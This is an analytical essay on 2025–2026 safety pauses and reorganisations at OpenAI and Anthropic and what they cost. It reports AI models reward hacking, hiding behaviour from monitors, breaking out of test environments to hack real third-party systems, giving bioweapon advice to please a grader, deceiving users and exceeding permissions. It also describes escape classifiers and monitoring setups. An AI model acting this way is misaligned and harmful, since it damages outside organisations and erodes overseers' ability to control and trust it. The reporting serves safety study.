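On 5 July 2023, OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a team that would try to work out within four years how to control AI much more intelligent than people. Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, led it. OpenAI said it would dedicate 20% of the compute it had secured by then to this effort. AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023) reported that Leike called 20% "not a small amount" and that most of the existing alignment team joined.

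Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved their Superalignment team. Popular Science's *OpenAI dissolved its team dedicated to preventing rogue AI* reported that Leike wrote he had disagreed with the company's leaders about its core priorities for quite some time. A few days later, Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, cited half a dozen people who said OpenAI had never given the team that compute. The team had an ordinary quarterly budget instead, and the company's leaders repeatedly refused its requests for more processors. A later New Yorker investigation put the team's share of compute at 1–2%, according to a daily.dev summary, *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent*.

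Goldman (2024), citing Bloomberg, reported that OpenAI would fold its Superalignment team into its broader research. OpenAI did not immediately respond to Quartz's request for comment. The change does not look like a considered choice between two ways of doing safety research, because OpenAI made it just after both of the team's leaders had resigned, Leike because of the company's priorities. There is still a reasonable argument for it, since safety researchers who work alongside the people building models may influence them more than a separate team could.

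OpenAI's promise was loosely worded. The company had said the compute would go towards solving the problem over the next four years and that it expected many teams to contribute, so some of the 20% could have gone to other groups. Kahn reported that there was no agreed way to calculate the share.

The team's share of compute depends heavily on how the promise is read. As an invented example, suppose OpenAI could use 100 units of compute a year when it made the promise, and its total then tripled every year. If the promise meant 20 units every year, the team would get 20% of all compute in the first year, about 7% in the second and 2% in the third. If it meant 20 units spread evenly over the four years, the team would get 5% in the first year, which is still more than double the 1–2% in the New Yorker's report. OpenAI might have intended to provide most of the compute later, but it dissolved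 the team after ten months of a four-year plan.

A promise of compute protects a team only if somebody reserves the processors. OpenAI's Superalignment team had to request its compute, much as the company's researchers later had to apply for credits, so it competed with products that brought in money. If OpenAI had reserved a fixed number of processors for the team, the company's leaders would have had to take them away openly to use them elsewhere. The team could also have planned large experiments without depending on the outcome of each request.

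OpenAI kept the results of the team's research, but many of the team's members left. In August 2024, Fortune's *Exodus at OpenAI* reported that nearly half of the company's staff working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can) had left. OpenAI probably lost some of what they knew about unfinished experiments.

### What a failure reveals about a method

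All three groups stopped work they had once thought promising, but this doesn't mean their methods were equally bad. A project's failure is evidence against its method only to the extent that a good method would have succeeded in the same circumstances.

Suppose people give a method a 50% chance of being good before trying it, and a bad method always fails. If a good method fails with probability g, then after one failure the chance that the method is good is g/(1 + g). The values of g below are invented.

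| Circumstances of the failure | Chance that a good method would also fail | Chance that the method is good, after the failure |
|---|---|---|
| A defined test on a suitable task | 20% | 17% |
| Several years without a decisive test | 60% | 38% |
| Too few resources to do the planned work | 95% | 49% |

DeepMind's work on SAEs is closest to the first row. Marks in effect objected that g was much higher than 20%, because even a perfect SAE might have lost to a linear probe on this task. The team responded by counting several failures on different tasks. Two independent tests, each with a g of 20%, would leave only a 4% chance that the method was good. The real tests were not fully independent, since some of the same people ran them and the SAEs had similar faults.

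MIRI's new directions fit the second row better. Its leaders knew far more about the work than anyone else, so their loss of hope is some evidence against the research. But research on basic questions often produces few results for years, and a different group might have seen the same results as slow progress. Outsiders can't tell which view was right, because most of the work was private.

The end of OpenAI's Superalignment team is little evidence that its approach to alignment was wrong, because the team couldn't get the processors for its experiments and would have struggled with almost any method. A laboratory that wanted to try the approach again would first need to make sure that the new team actually received its compute.

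## Anthropic's move of staff to security and training quality in 2026

OpenAI's Superalignment team had to compete with products for compute. By contrast, in April 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, moved engineers from its products and researchers from its next models to work on security and safeguards. That year it also discarded part of a training run, stopped changing its RL environments for about a month, and paused some training and testing after Claude models broke into other organisations' systems.

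Most of what outsiders know about these decisions comes from Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August 2026. The table lists the decisions in order.

| When (2026) | What Anthropic did | What it interrupted |
|---|---|---|
| February | Discarded three days of RL training | One run, for the model Mythos Preview |
| April | Froze changes to its RL environments for about a month | New and revised environments |
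| April to early summer | Moved about 150 product engineers and some researchers to security and related work | Most new features, some pretraining and RL research |
| After the July incidents | Paused some cybersecurity tests and higher-risk RL environments | Testing and part of the training of unreleased models |

### Three days of discarded training

In February Anthropic's staff noticed that Mythos Preview had started writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code and replies, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. Some RL environments included a reviewer, and the model had carried the habit over to the others. It was also gaming a reward for honesty by adding too many disclaimers. Anthropic treated both as signs of reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward without doing the task as intended. It returned to a checkpoint from before the model had learned these habits, changed the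 environments to avoid teaching the habits again, and resumed training.

Rolling back to a sound checkpoint is cheap if somebody notices the fault early. Suppose a run uses 20,000 processors at $3 an hour each, which costs $1.44 million a day. Discarding three days of training wastes about $4.3 million, and discarding thirty wastes about $43 million. After thirty days, other people may also have tested the faulty model, designed new environments around its weaknesses or trained another model on its answers, and they would have to redo some of that work.

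An earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, had a similar fault, a tendency to reward hack, which Anthropic did not detect until late in training. At that point a developer has to throw away much of the run, try to train the habit out, or release the model with it. After that experience, Anthropic started building tools to monitor what its models learned in RL. Part of the money it spent on them should count towards the cost of a three-day rollback, because without regular checks the loss might have been far larger.

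A rollback removes only the faults that people have noticed. In a later assessment of the summer's incidents, Anthropic recalled that Mythos Preview had acted recklessly in other ways, such as using low-level access to a computer's processes to search for users' credentials.

### Freezing the RL environments

By spring 2026, Anthropic had software that reviewed every RL environment before and during training, but a person still had to decide what to do about each one it flagged. The company was producing environments faster than it could check them. Staff also found that a fraction of training runs had accidentally trained on the model's chain of thought, which Anthropic tries to avoid because it might teach a model to hide its real reasoning. Staff traced the mistake to several misconfigurations in the shared code that ran the environments, which had become messy as people added to it.

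In April Anthropic froze all changes to the environments it uses to train its production models. Over the next month or so, the teams responsible for monitoring and environment quality rebuilt the shared code and made every environment and reward follow an agreed specification. Meanwhile, the people who had built the environments tested and repaired them. Reviewers had to recertify each repaired environment before it could be used in another training run.

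Shared code is hard to rebuild while colleagues keep adding to it, because engineers must adapt their repairs to each addition. A freeze on additions avoids this problem and also prevents new faults. For example, a hypothetical company with 100 faulty environments that normally introduces 10 more each week would have only the original 100 to fix during a freeze.

| Faults repaired each week | Weeks to clear them without a freeze | Weeks to clear them with a freeze |
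|---|---|---|
| 10 | Never | 10 |
| 15 | 20 | 6.7 |
| 25 | 6.7 | 4 |

If staff can repair only 10 faults a week, they never catch up without a freeze. At 25 a week, the freeze saves less than three weeks, but the company might not reach that rate without the freeze. Anthropic could ask the people who built the environments to help with repairs partly because those people weren't allowed to add anything new.

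During the freeze Anthropic flagged more than 10% of the environments in its production mix. The problems included broken tasks, misconfigurations and reward hacking, so only some of the flagged environments were teaching models to cheat. A substantial backlog had built up despite the automated review. Anthropic's models may have trained on some of these environments for months, and repairing an environment doesn't undo what a model has already learned from it.

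Anthropic found that human reviewers in the new process had sometimes dismissed correct warnings from the monitoring software as false alarms, which left flawed environments in training for longer. Reviewers with long queues have an obvious reason to do this. The company said it was tightening the rules for dismissing warnings, which should catch more faults but will also give reviewers more work.

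### Moving 150 engineers

In early April, Anthropic's security team began directing a company-wide security effort that took priority over other work, including research where necessary. The team thought the company's exposure was growing faster than its defences, because Mythos was valuable enough to attract well-funded attackers and staff were using autonomous agents on a much larger scale.

Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Some researchers moved temporarily from pretraining or RL to safeguards and security, and product teams stopped developing most new features. Among other improvements, the company reduced the number of people and automated accounts with standing access to model weights or customer data, blocked outgoing traffic from its computing clusters by default, and retired old infrastructure.

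Each team had to meet strict exit criteria before it returned to its previous work, and most had done so by early summer. With a fixed end date, a team can go back before the job is finished. Exit criteria prevent this and give product managers who want their engineers back a reason to help them finish. But a company can set the criteria too low, or choose criteria that are easy to check rather than important. Anthropic's post doesn't list the criteria, so outsiders can't tell how demanding they were.

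Anthropic probably avoided some of the drawbacks that Hill and colleagues found when scientists changed topic. The security team could direct newcomers, and most teams were away from their usual work for only a few months. Reliability and privacy are also familiar problems for many product engineers. The work was less familiar to the researchers who left pretraining, and they may have contributed less at first.

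### The pauses after July

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The UK AI Security Institute reported another case from its own testing on 4 August. Anthropic paused external cybersecurity tests of unreleased models, briefly paused internal ones, and paused higher-risk RL environments for several weeks. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* reports that the company wanted time to install real-time monitoring and strengthen the isolated systems in which models run.

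For the tests, Anthropic built a classifier that blocks an action if a model seems to be trying to escape, then ends the task and alerts a person. RL needed a modified version, because a model that loses reward whenever the classifier catches it might learn to avoid being caught rather than to behave. By the end of August most RL had resumed, but some high-risk environments still needed a manual review, and others an improved classifier.

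Some news reports mixed up the spring and summer changes. Axios listed the transfer of 150 engineers among the changes made after the incidents, without saying that it had started in April. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* made the transfer sound new by stating that the company "is seconding" them. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, gave the correct month but described the summer pause as applying to the training of unreleased models, which sounds broader than the pause in higher-risk environments that Anthropic reported.

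Anthropic transferred the staff before it discovered the incidents disclosed on 30 July, so the move was a precaution, not a response to them. The incidents still went unnoticed at the time. The spring effort had concentrated on Anthropic's own systems, while the incidents happened in a test environment run by a third party, where somebody had left internet access open by mistake. Anthropic monitored some high-risk tests as they ran, but it generally reviewed only a sample of the records afterwards.

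One of the incidents happened in January 2026, before the spring effort began, but Anthropic did not find it until August. A thorough search of old test records in April might have revealed the problem months earlier. When the company later widened its search, it scanned about 481 million records and had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant. Exit criteria can't help with a risk nobody thought to include, so every team could have met its criteria while the gap in third-party testing remained.

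Anthropic decided on these pauses case by case. *Anthropic ditches its core safety promise* (Duffy and Eadicicco, 2026) reported that the company had already dropped its pledge to pause training if it couldn't keep its models safe. OpenAI also paused some training that summer. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the pauses were a good first step but that the industry needed predictable, verifiable slowdowns. He added that companies still seemed to lack serious preventive controls.

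### An experiment with 80 flawed environments

Anthropic suspected that flaws in its training environments had contributed to the incidents. To see what might have happened without its quality controls, it trained a model comparable to its large Opus models on 80 flawed RL environments. Each was a real environment that either monitoring had caught a model exploiting during an actual training run or reviewers had found a model could exploit.

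The resulting model was strongly motivated to get high scores and willing to do harmful things to get them. Researchers tested it in simulations based partly on that summer's incidents. Another language model made up the response to each action, so no real system was at risk. The model tended to break out of its simulated test environment and attack other simulated systems. It was also willing to tamper with its own reward, give advice on making biological weapons when this would satisfy a grader, and repeatedly try to get around safety monitoring so it could cheat.

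Anthropic ran the cybersecurity simulations on the same model before its extra training and on several of its public models, and none misbehaved to the same degree. The comparison with the earlier version shows that the model did not start out this way, but it doesn't show whether the amount of RL or its quality was responsible, because the two versions differ in both. The public models had also been through a great deal of RL, which suggests that the amount alone was not the cause. Training another copy on repaired versions of the same 80 environments would separate the two effects more cleanly.

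This experiment comes closer than most evidence to showing how a programme would have gone if its managers had not changed course, but it is a deliberate worst case. Every environment in it had a flaw, whereas Anthropic flagged a little over 10% of its production mix. If harm grows in proportion to the share of flawed environments, the normal mix would have done much less damage. Harm may not grow that way, though, because a bad habit can spread well beyond the tasks where a model learned it. Mythos Preview learned to address a reviewer in some environments and then did so everywhere. Repeating the experiment with different shares of flawed environments would show how much quality control is enough.

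A 2025 Anthropic study found that models that learned to hack coding tasks then misbehaved on unrelated ones. Golechha, Black and Bloom, of the UK AI Security Institute, reproduced part of this effect in their own training environments in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*.

Anthropic's later investigation of the incidents gives more mixed support. The company looked in particular at biased reasoning, a model's tendency to interpret evidence in whatever way lets it continue with its task, and found no single cause in its training. Examples appeared in RL runs but did not become more common as training went on, which suggests that the environments weren't directly rewarding biased reasoning. Adding environments designed to teach good behaviour did reduce it. Repairing flawed environments is therefore unlikely to be enough on its own.

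Newer models did better in a simulation of the most serious incident. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic thinks updated environments may explain the improvement. It is too early to credit the April freeze. Mythos 5, the worst of these models, came out after the freeze, although some of its training may have taken place before the repairs. Anthropic's tests before release had not shown that the problem was this severe.

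The experiment doesn't measure the losses from staying on course, but a manager can estimate when a freeze would save time. Suppose a freeze delays the next model by one month, and a serious incident would halt training for six. The freeze saves time on average if it lowers the chance of such an incident by more than about 17 percentage points. If an incident would halt training for only one month, the freeze can't save time on average. The summer's pauses covered only part of Anthropic's training and lasted several weeks, so the better argument for the freeze is that it could reduce the risk of a reckless model harming other people.

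### What the changes cost

The reassigned engineers' pay was probably a small part of the cost. If 150 people were away for three months at an assumed $500,000 a year each, their pay came to about $19 million. Much of that paid for useful security work, so the switching cost was smaller. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion, according to the blogger thezvi in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. If postponing new features reduced that by 1%, the company lost $168 million in sales, about nine times the engineers' pay.

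Nobody outside the company knows whether sales fell by 1%, by more, or not at all. Anthropic has not said which features it postponed, how late they were, or how many researchers left pretraining and RL. Revenue grew by 45% over those three months, which thezvi considered slow by Anthropic's standards. He blamed users' dislike of several recent Claude models, a strong competing model from OpenAI, and concerns about how Anthropic's Fable model retained data. None of these is clearly linked to the spring reassignment, although a product team that has stopped adding features is less able to respond to a competitor.

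The American government also disrupted Anthropic's sales that summer. On 9 June the company released Claude Fable 5, a version of Mythos with stronger safeguards, which led the major benchmarks. Three days later a national security order barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic had to disable both for all customers, according to The Next Web. Any estimate of the staff move's cost based on that summer's revenue would have to exclude the effect of this order.

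Anthropic was still able to release a leading model, Fable 5, two months after the reassignment began. But much of the work on it may have been finished by April, and the absence of pretraining researchers would affect later models more. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that three unreleased models completed training in July, August–September and September–October. The company therefore kept training new models during the pauses.

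In an investigation described in the same article, METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic's benchmark scores had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 2.8. This is good evidence that the changes did not seriously slow the company down, but it doesn't rule out a smaller slowdown. Losing a whole month of progress would lower growth over a year by only about 8%, too little to detect within such a wide range. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, METR's researchers also disagreed with each other on some points, and Anthropic's redactions limited the detail they could publish.

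Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company has often given up revenue or substantial parts of its lead for the sake of caution, but he gives no amounts in the passage. He was slightly more specific in an October remark quoted in Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, where he wrote that Anthropic had held Mythos back from February to June and had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". That loss came from delaying a release, which is separate from any loss caused by moving staff.

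### A second transfer in the autumn

In September, after the spring effort, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies needed to slow the growth of their models' capabilities as well as invest in safety. By the end of November Anthropic had moved dozens more technical staff to security and alignment, mostly from RL, pretraining and the teams that run its models, and was moving over 100 others. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company had also found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its systems. This number doesn't prove that the spring's exit criteria were too lenient, because some of the issues may have been new or newly detectable, as AI had made such flaws much easier to find.

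This time Anthropic also said how long the delay would be. It moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, and said it would wait longer if its safety work wasn't ready. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Postponing a run before it starts wastes no training, and the processors can do other work. The main loss is time relative to competitors. Amodei says leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A six-week delay would use up nearly half of a three-month lead.

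Outsiders can't check the original date or when the new run begins, as Tech Trenches points out. Anthropic's October filing for its sale of shares is better evidence that a delay took place, because a false statement in it could have serious legal consequences. In the filing, Anthropic said it had postponed pretraining for more than a month and warned that such pauses could reduce revenue and help competitors, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures*. The filing doesn't show what the delay cost, and Anthropic had no second team training the same model on the original schedule to compare against.

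## OpenAI's training pauses in 2026

OpenAI twice interrupted work that was already under way, in the summer of 2026 and in late September, and cancelled the release of a model it had planned to launch in October. Anthropic, by contrast, delayed its next model before training had begun.

The first pause came after OpenAI's models broke out of a controlled test environment in July and hacked the systems of Hugging Face and four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). The table lists OpenAI's main decisions and announcements from then on.

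| Date (2026) | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| After the July incident | Stopped risky uses of its frontier models in research, and paused some RL training for two weeks |
| 7 August | Found that its unreleased model Astra might have critical cyber capability |
| 18 August | Announced the two-week pause, with its largest RL run still on hold |
| 28 August | Restarted the large run |
| 3 September | Began releasing GPT-6 Astra |
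| 20 September | Stopped a training run after a second incident, and later paused other work on its most capable models |
| 28 September | Confirmed that it had dropped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra |
| 1 October | Resumed RL training and internal use of its frontier models |
| 23 October | Announced the restart |

### The summer pause

OpenAI paused RL training for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. According to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company used the time to strengthen its research environments, test them for weaknesses and extend its monitoring.

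On 7 August OpenAI found that Astra might reach the Critical level for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities. A model at this level can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. This concern was separate from the July incident, in which Astra had played no part. In response, OpenAI required monitoring whenever anyone ran Astra with tools, even outside training and evaluation.

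The largest planned RL run, for future versions of Astra, stayed on hold until 28 August, at least ten days after the two-week pause had ended. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes this as restarting a paused run, but OpenAI had called the run "planned" in its August announcement, so it is unclear whether training had begun. OpenAI lost time either way, but it could resume from a checkpoint if training had begun and had no training to lose if it hadn't.

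Some smaller experimental runs were still on hold on 1 September, when OpenAI confirmed that Astra met the Critical threshold, so some of the work stopped for longer than the two weeks usually described. Smaller training runs and evaluations continued while the largest run was on hold, so calling the summer's events a two-week pause also exaggerates how much stopped.

OpenAI began releasing Astra to selected customers on 3 September, 27 days after the first warning about its cyber capability. It limited access to the most advanced cyber functions. The company acknowledged delaying parts of Astra's development and release but gave no original date, so the 27 days can't be read as the length of the delay.

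### How OpenAI sorted the work

OpenAI restarted some work before it had secured everything. Immediately after the July incident, it stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It restored code execution fairly quickly, in a more restricted form. Staff then reviewed the workloads (individual training runs, evaluations and experiments) one at a time. Some resumed under the new controls, while others needed further changes first.

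Suppose a laboratory has ten workloads and reviews them one after another, taking two days for each. If it restarts nothing until it has reviewed all ten, each workload loses 20 days, for a total of 200 workload-days. If it restarts each workload as soon as it passes, the total is 2 + 4 + … + 20 = 110 workload-days, or 45% less. The saving depends on being able to judge workloads separately. If they share a faulty service, it may not be safe to restart any of them until engineers have repaired that service.

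The order of review also affects how long each workload waits. OpenAI moved its safety and alignment work to the new environments first. If three of the ten workloads are safety research, they wait an average of 4 days at the front of the queue and 18 days at the back. Putting them at the front rather than the back makes each of the other seven wait 6 days longer.

OpenAI had a practical reason to accept this. It wanted more evidence that its models were aligned before it went ahead with the largest RL run, and safety researchers couldn't produce that evidence while their experiments were on hold. If safety work had stopped for as long as everything else, the pause might have lasted longer.

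The company applied its strictest security to Astra and to all cyber-related work. On 18 August, a significant number of Astra workloads still had to be moved to environments that met this standard. Some safety research needs the most capable models, so prioritising safety research may not have been enough to restart all of it quickly.

### The September pause

OpenAI's second interruption began when an agent gained limited internet access during a training run in which it should have had none. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* dates the incident to 2 September, but OpenAI's own report, as described in IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models*, dates it to 20 September.

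The later date, 20 September, also fits OpenAI's account of the restart. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company's statement that it resumed on 1 October, 11 days later. A pause that began on 2 September would have lasted 29 days. The most likely explanation for NDTV's date seems to be a dropped zero.

Most of OpenAI's work probably stopped for less than 11 days. The company first halted the affected run and "subsequently" decided to pause other work on its most capable models. That wider pause had begun by 27 September, when IANS reported it, so it lasted between 4 and 11 days.

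The scope of the wider pause is also uncertain. OpenAI wrote that it would pause "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for these models, where inference means running a model to produce output. All training stopped if "with tool-use" applies only to inference, but pretraining could continue if it applies to the whole list, because a model learning to predict text doesn't use tools. The second reading is more likely because OpenAI's announcement of the restart mentioned only RL training and internal inference.

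The clearest loss was the model involved in the incident, which OpenAI decided not to resume training even though the reward had correctly penalised the behaviour. In February, Anthropic had dealt with Mythos Preview's bad habits by returning to a sound checkpoint from three days earlier. OpenAI's choice was more expensive, but it avoided having to judge which checkpoint was sound. OpenAI has not disclosed how far the training had got, so the value of the abandoned work is unknown.

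OpenAI spent the pause testing its defences with teams of AI agents that tried to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown weaknesses, which OpenAI repaired before it restarted training. One was in Brotli, a data compression tool used in popular web software, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Brotli's developers have since released corrected versions, so companies unconnected to OpenAI also benefited from the pause. OpenAI also barred internet access for frontier training.

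These findings are good evidence that the summer's work had left serious gaps, but weaker evidence that the gaps are now closed, because OpenAI designed the tests and judged the results. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to keep AI systems under control, published a partly independent check. In a pilot review earlier in the year, they had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have left hundreds of an agent's actions unmonitored. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified this.

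### The cancelled release of GPT-6.1 Astra

During the September pause, OpenAI also dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that people had expected a major improvement over GPT-6 Astra, especially on tasks done without human help. *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* (Moon, 2026) cites a New York Times report that the model had not met safety standards.

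According to Mediafax's *OpenAI abandonează GPT-6.1 Astra înainte de lansare*, a Romanian summary of Reuters' reporting, OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said GPT-6.1 Astra had become less inclined to avoid tasks. But she said it did not reliably stay within its permissions or tell users accurately what it had done. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor.

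This setback was surprising because four weeks earlier OpenAI had described GPT-6 Astra as its most aligned model to date. In one test, researchers gave models very hard security tasks and checked whether they attacked the surrounding systems instead of solving the task. The older GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, tried to do so in 56% of tests, and GPT-6 Astra never did. OpenAI attributed Astra's good results to several long-running lines of alignment research, so the two-week pause can explain little of the improvement. GPT-6.1's results suggest that a new version can lose some of this improvement, even one from the same company only weeks later.

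OpenAI reportedly plans to reuse GPT-6.1's base model, which would preserve most of the expensive work. In a hypothetical case where pretraining takes eight months and post-training takes two, repeating only the post-training would delay the model by two months, rather than the ten needed to start again. The company can also keep the tests that exposed the problem.

Reusing the base model is a good choice only if the fault arose in post-training. If the base model contributed to the deception, the next version might inherit the problem, and OpenAI would have to train it out again. OpenAI took a similar risk with its Dota 2 agent, and the patched version ended up weaker than one trained from scratch.

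Customers still had access to a leading model, GPT-6 Astra, so they lost only the difference between the two versions. OpenAI gave no new release date. The loss to the company will depend on how long the replacement takes and how many customers choose a competitor's model in the meantime.

### What the pauses and the monitoring cost

OpenAI wrote that meeting its new security standards had required substantial engineering and caused "great cost and delays" to frontier research, but it did not give a total cost. The cost of the paused processors is particularly hard to estimate, because many of them could do other work.

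OpenAI committed $50 billion to compute for 2026, or about $1.9 billion every two weeks. If the paused training would have used 10% of that, the pause affected about $190 million of processor time. If half of those processors did equally useful work during the pause, the loss would be about $95 million. Both percentages are invented, and the result would change in proportion to either of them.

Before the July incident, OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on internal use of its frontier models and on frontier RL runs. It now requires monitoring for all RL training and evaluations that involve tools, for any model at least as capable as Sol. Small detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token it produces and pass anything suspicious to larger automated investigators, which examine the model's reasoning and actions. If the system reports a likely breach of a critical security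 boundary, staff should pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

This monitoring uses roughly 20% as much compute as the inference it covers, though OpenAI says the proportion varies substantially. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that a spokesperson linked the figure to internal research. The percentage is relative to monitored inference, not to all of OpenAI's compute. If monitored inference made up 30% of all compute, monitoring would add the equivalent of 6% of the total (0.3 × 20%).

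The next table converts this overhead into time for a hypothetical laboratory that can't buy more processors and whose progress depends entirely on compute.

| Share of all compute that is monitored | Overhead | Extra time for a year's work |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2% | 1 week |
| 30% | 6% | 3 weeks |
| 60% | 12% | 6 weeks |

In the middle case, a year of monitoring delays the laboratory by more than OpenAI's two-week pause did. This overhead recurs every year, although it may shrink as engineers find ways to detect problems with less compute. Commentators have focused far more on the pauses, but monitoring could easily cause the longer delay. The table also leaves out false alarms, which would add interruptions even if the detectors used no compute.

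The cost of investigating the July incident is separate from the cost of pausing, because OpenAI would have needed to find out what its agents had done even if it had kept training.

### Did the pauses slow OpenAI's progress?

A two-week pause is too short to show up in the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. The best model's score has been rising by about 15 points a year, or about 0.6 points every two weeks, while Epoch AI's revisions to a model's score can be as large as a point.

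Combining OpenAI's two pauses barely helps. The figures below assume that all progress stops during a pause, which overstates the loss.

| Pause | Length | Lost progress on the index |
|---|---|---|
| The summer RL pause | 14 days | 0.6 points |
| The September pause, at its longest | 11 days | 0.5 points |
| Both together | 25 days | 1.0 points |
| A hypothetical three-month pause | 91 days | 3.7 points |

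Even a three-month pause might be hard to recognise. The index can change only when there is a new model to test, and companies release models at irregular intervals. If OpenAI releases a model two weeks late, the model will get the same score as it would have on time, and outsiders would notice the delay only if they knew the original date. The highest score on the index may also belong to a competitor, in which case a pause at OpenAI wouldn't affect it.

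The September pause came after Astra's release and can't have affected that model's score. The summer pause covered some of Astra's training, but much of the work on the model was already complete. The effects of both pauses would appear mainly in later models, mixed with the effects of new methods, more processors and the decision to drop GPT-6.1.

OpenAI's internal records would be much more informative. The company could compare each run's planned dates with the actual ones, and use processor logs to see which machines stood idle and which moved to other tasks. It could also compare similar experiments that restarted on different dates for reasons unrelated to their promise. The difference in their progress would give a fair estimate of how much each week on hold delayed the work. This wouldn't work for the largest RL run, which OpenAI held back because it was unusual.

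An outside investigator would need access to these records for the estimate to be credible. METR's study of Anthropic measured the company's overall progress and was too imprecise to detect the loss of a single month. Records of individual runs could give a more precise estimate.

### Rivals and the risk of another incident

OpenAI's competitors could keep working while it paused. If OpenAI had a three-month lead, losing 25 days would use up more than a quarter of it. There is also a safety argument against pausing alone. If the companies that pause fall behind, the most advanced models will come from companies less willing to stop.

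OpenAI probably lost less ground than this in 2026, because it kept part of its research going, Anthropic also paused some training that summer, and Meta delayed its personal agent. The argument is stronger when pauses are longer or more frequent, particularly if the same company has to pause each time.

The argument for pausing is that continuing would have cost more. By late October OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Another serious attack could have led to lawsuits, lost customers or a government order like the one that forced Anthropic to disable Fable 5 in June. OpenAI would have had little control over how long such an interruption lasted.

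The red-team results support this argument for the September pause. If OpenAI had kept training, its models would have worked in environments with weaknesses that agents could find. Nobody knows whether a model would have exploited them during ordinary training, when it is working on other tasks rather than searching for a way out.

The effect of the summer pause is less clear. The second incident happened just over three weeks after the large RL run restarted, so the new controls were not enough to prevent it. But this incident was much less serious than the first, and OpenAI responded by stopping the run. The better controls may have limited the damage, or the agent in September may have had a less dangerous task.

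Preventing the July incident might have set OpenAI back less than either pausing or continuing. OpenAI believes, from tests it ran afterwards, that the safeguards it already used in its products would have stopped the incident. If so, it had the necessary tools but had not applied them to all of its research. At the invented overhead of 6%, six months of monitoring would have delayed the company's work by about a week and a half, less than the two-week pause alone. The company would have had to monitor everything, because it couldn't have known in advance which evaluation would go wrong.

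OpenAI has continued to defend its approach in *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November. The company cites the training pauses and its decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra, and accepts that its requirements slow releases in exchange for greater confidence in them. OpenAI has good reason to present the pauses this way because it is preparing to sell shares to the public, but it also gave up a planned release, which is more persuasive than a statement of principle.

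Competitors are unlikely to match a pause they hear about too late. OpenAI announced the summer pause after it had ended, and the October restart 22 days after it happened. But it disclosed the September pause while it was still in force, which gave other companies at least a few days to respond.

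## Management practices that limit the cost, and the evidence for them

OpenAI designed many of its 2026 controls after something had gone wrong. Managers can also prepare for a change of direction before they need one. They can decide in advance what result would end a line of work, fund it in stages, design it so that one part can change without the others, and promise publicly to stop it if it becomes unsafe. The evidence for these practices ranges from randomised trials to single cases, and very little of it comes from AI laboratories.

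### Deciding in advance what would end the work

A team that starts a project without saying what would count as failure can nearly always find a reason to continue. It can blame a disappointing result on a bug, too little data or bad luck, and sometimes it will be right. A result is harder to explain away if the team has already agreed on a measure, a threshold and a date. For example, a laboratory might agree to drop a new training recipe unless it cuts compute by at least 10% on three small models by the end of March.

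The usual argument for such a rule is that people escalate their commitment to failing projects. In *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy*, Staw (1976) had 240 business students play a manager investing a company's money. Some chose the first investment themselves, while others took over after someone else had chosen. All of them then learned how the investment had turned out and decided how much more to invest. Students who were responsible for a failing choice committed the most new money to it. The standard explanation is self-justification, meaning that people put more into a bad decision to show that it was sensible.

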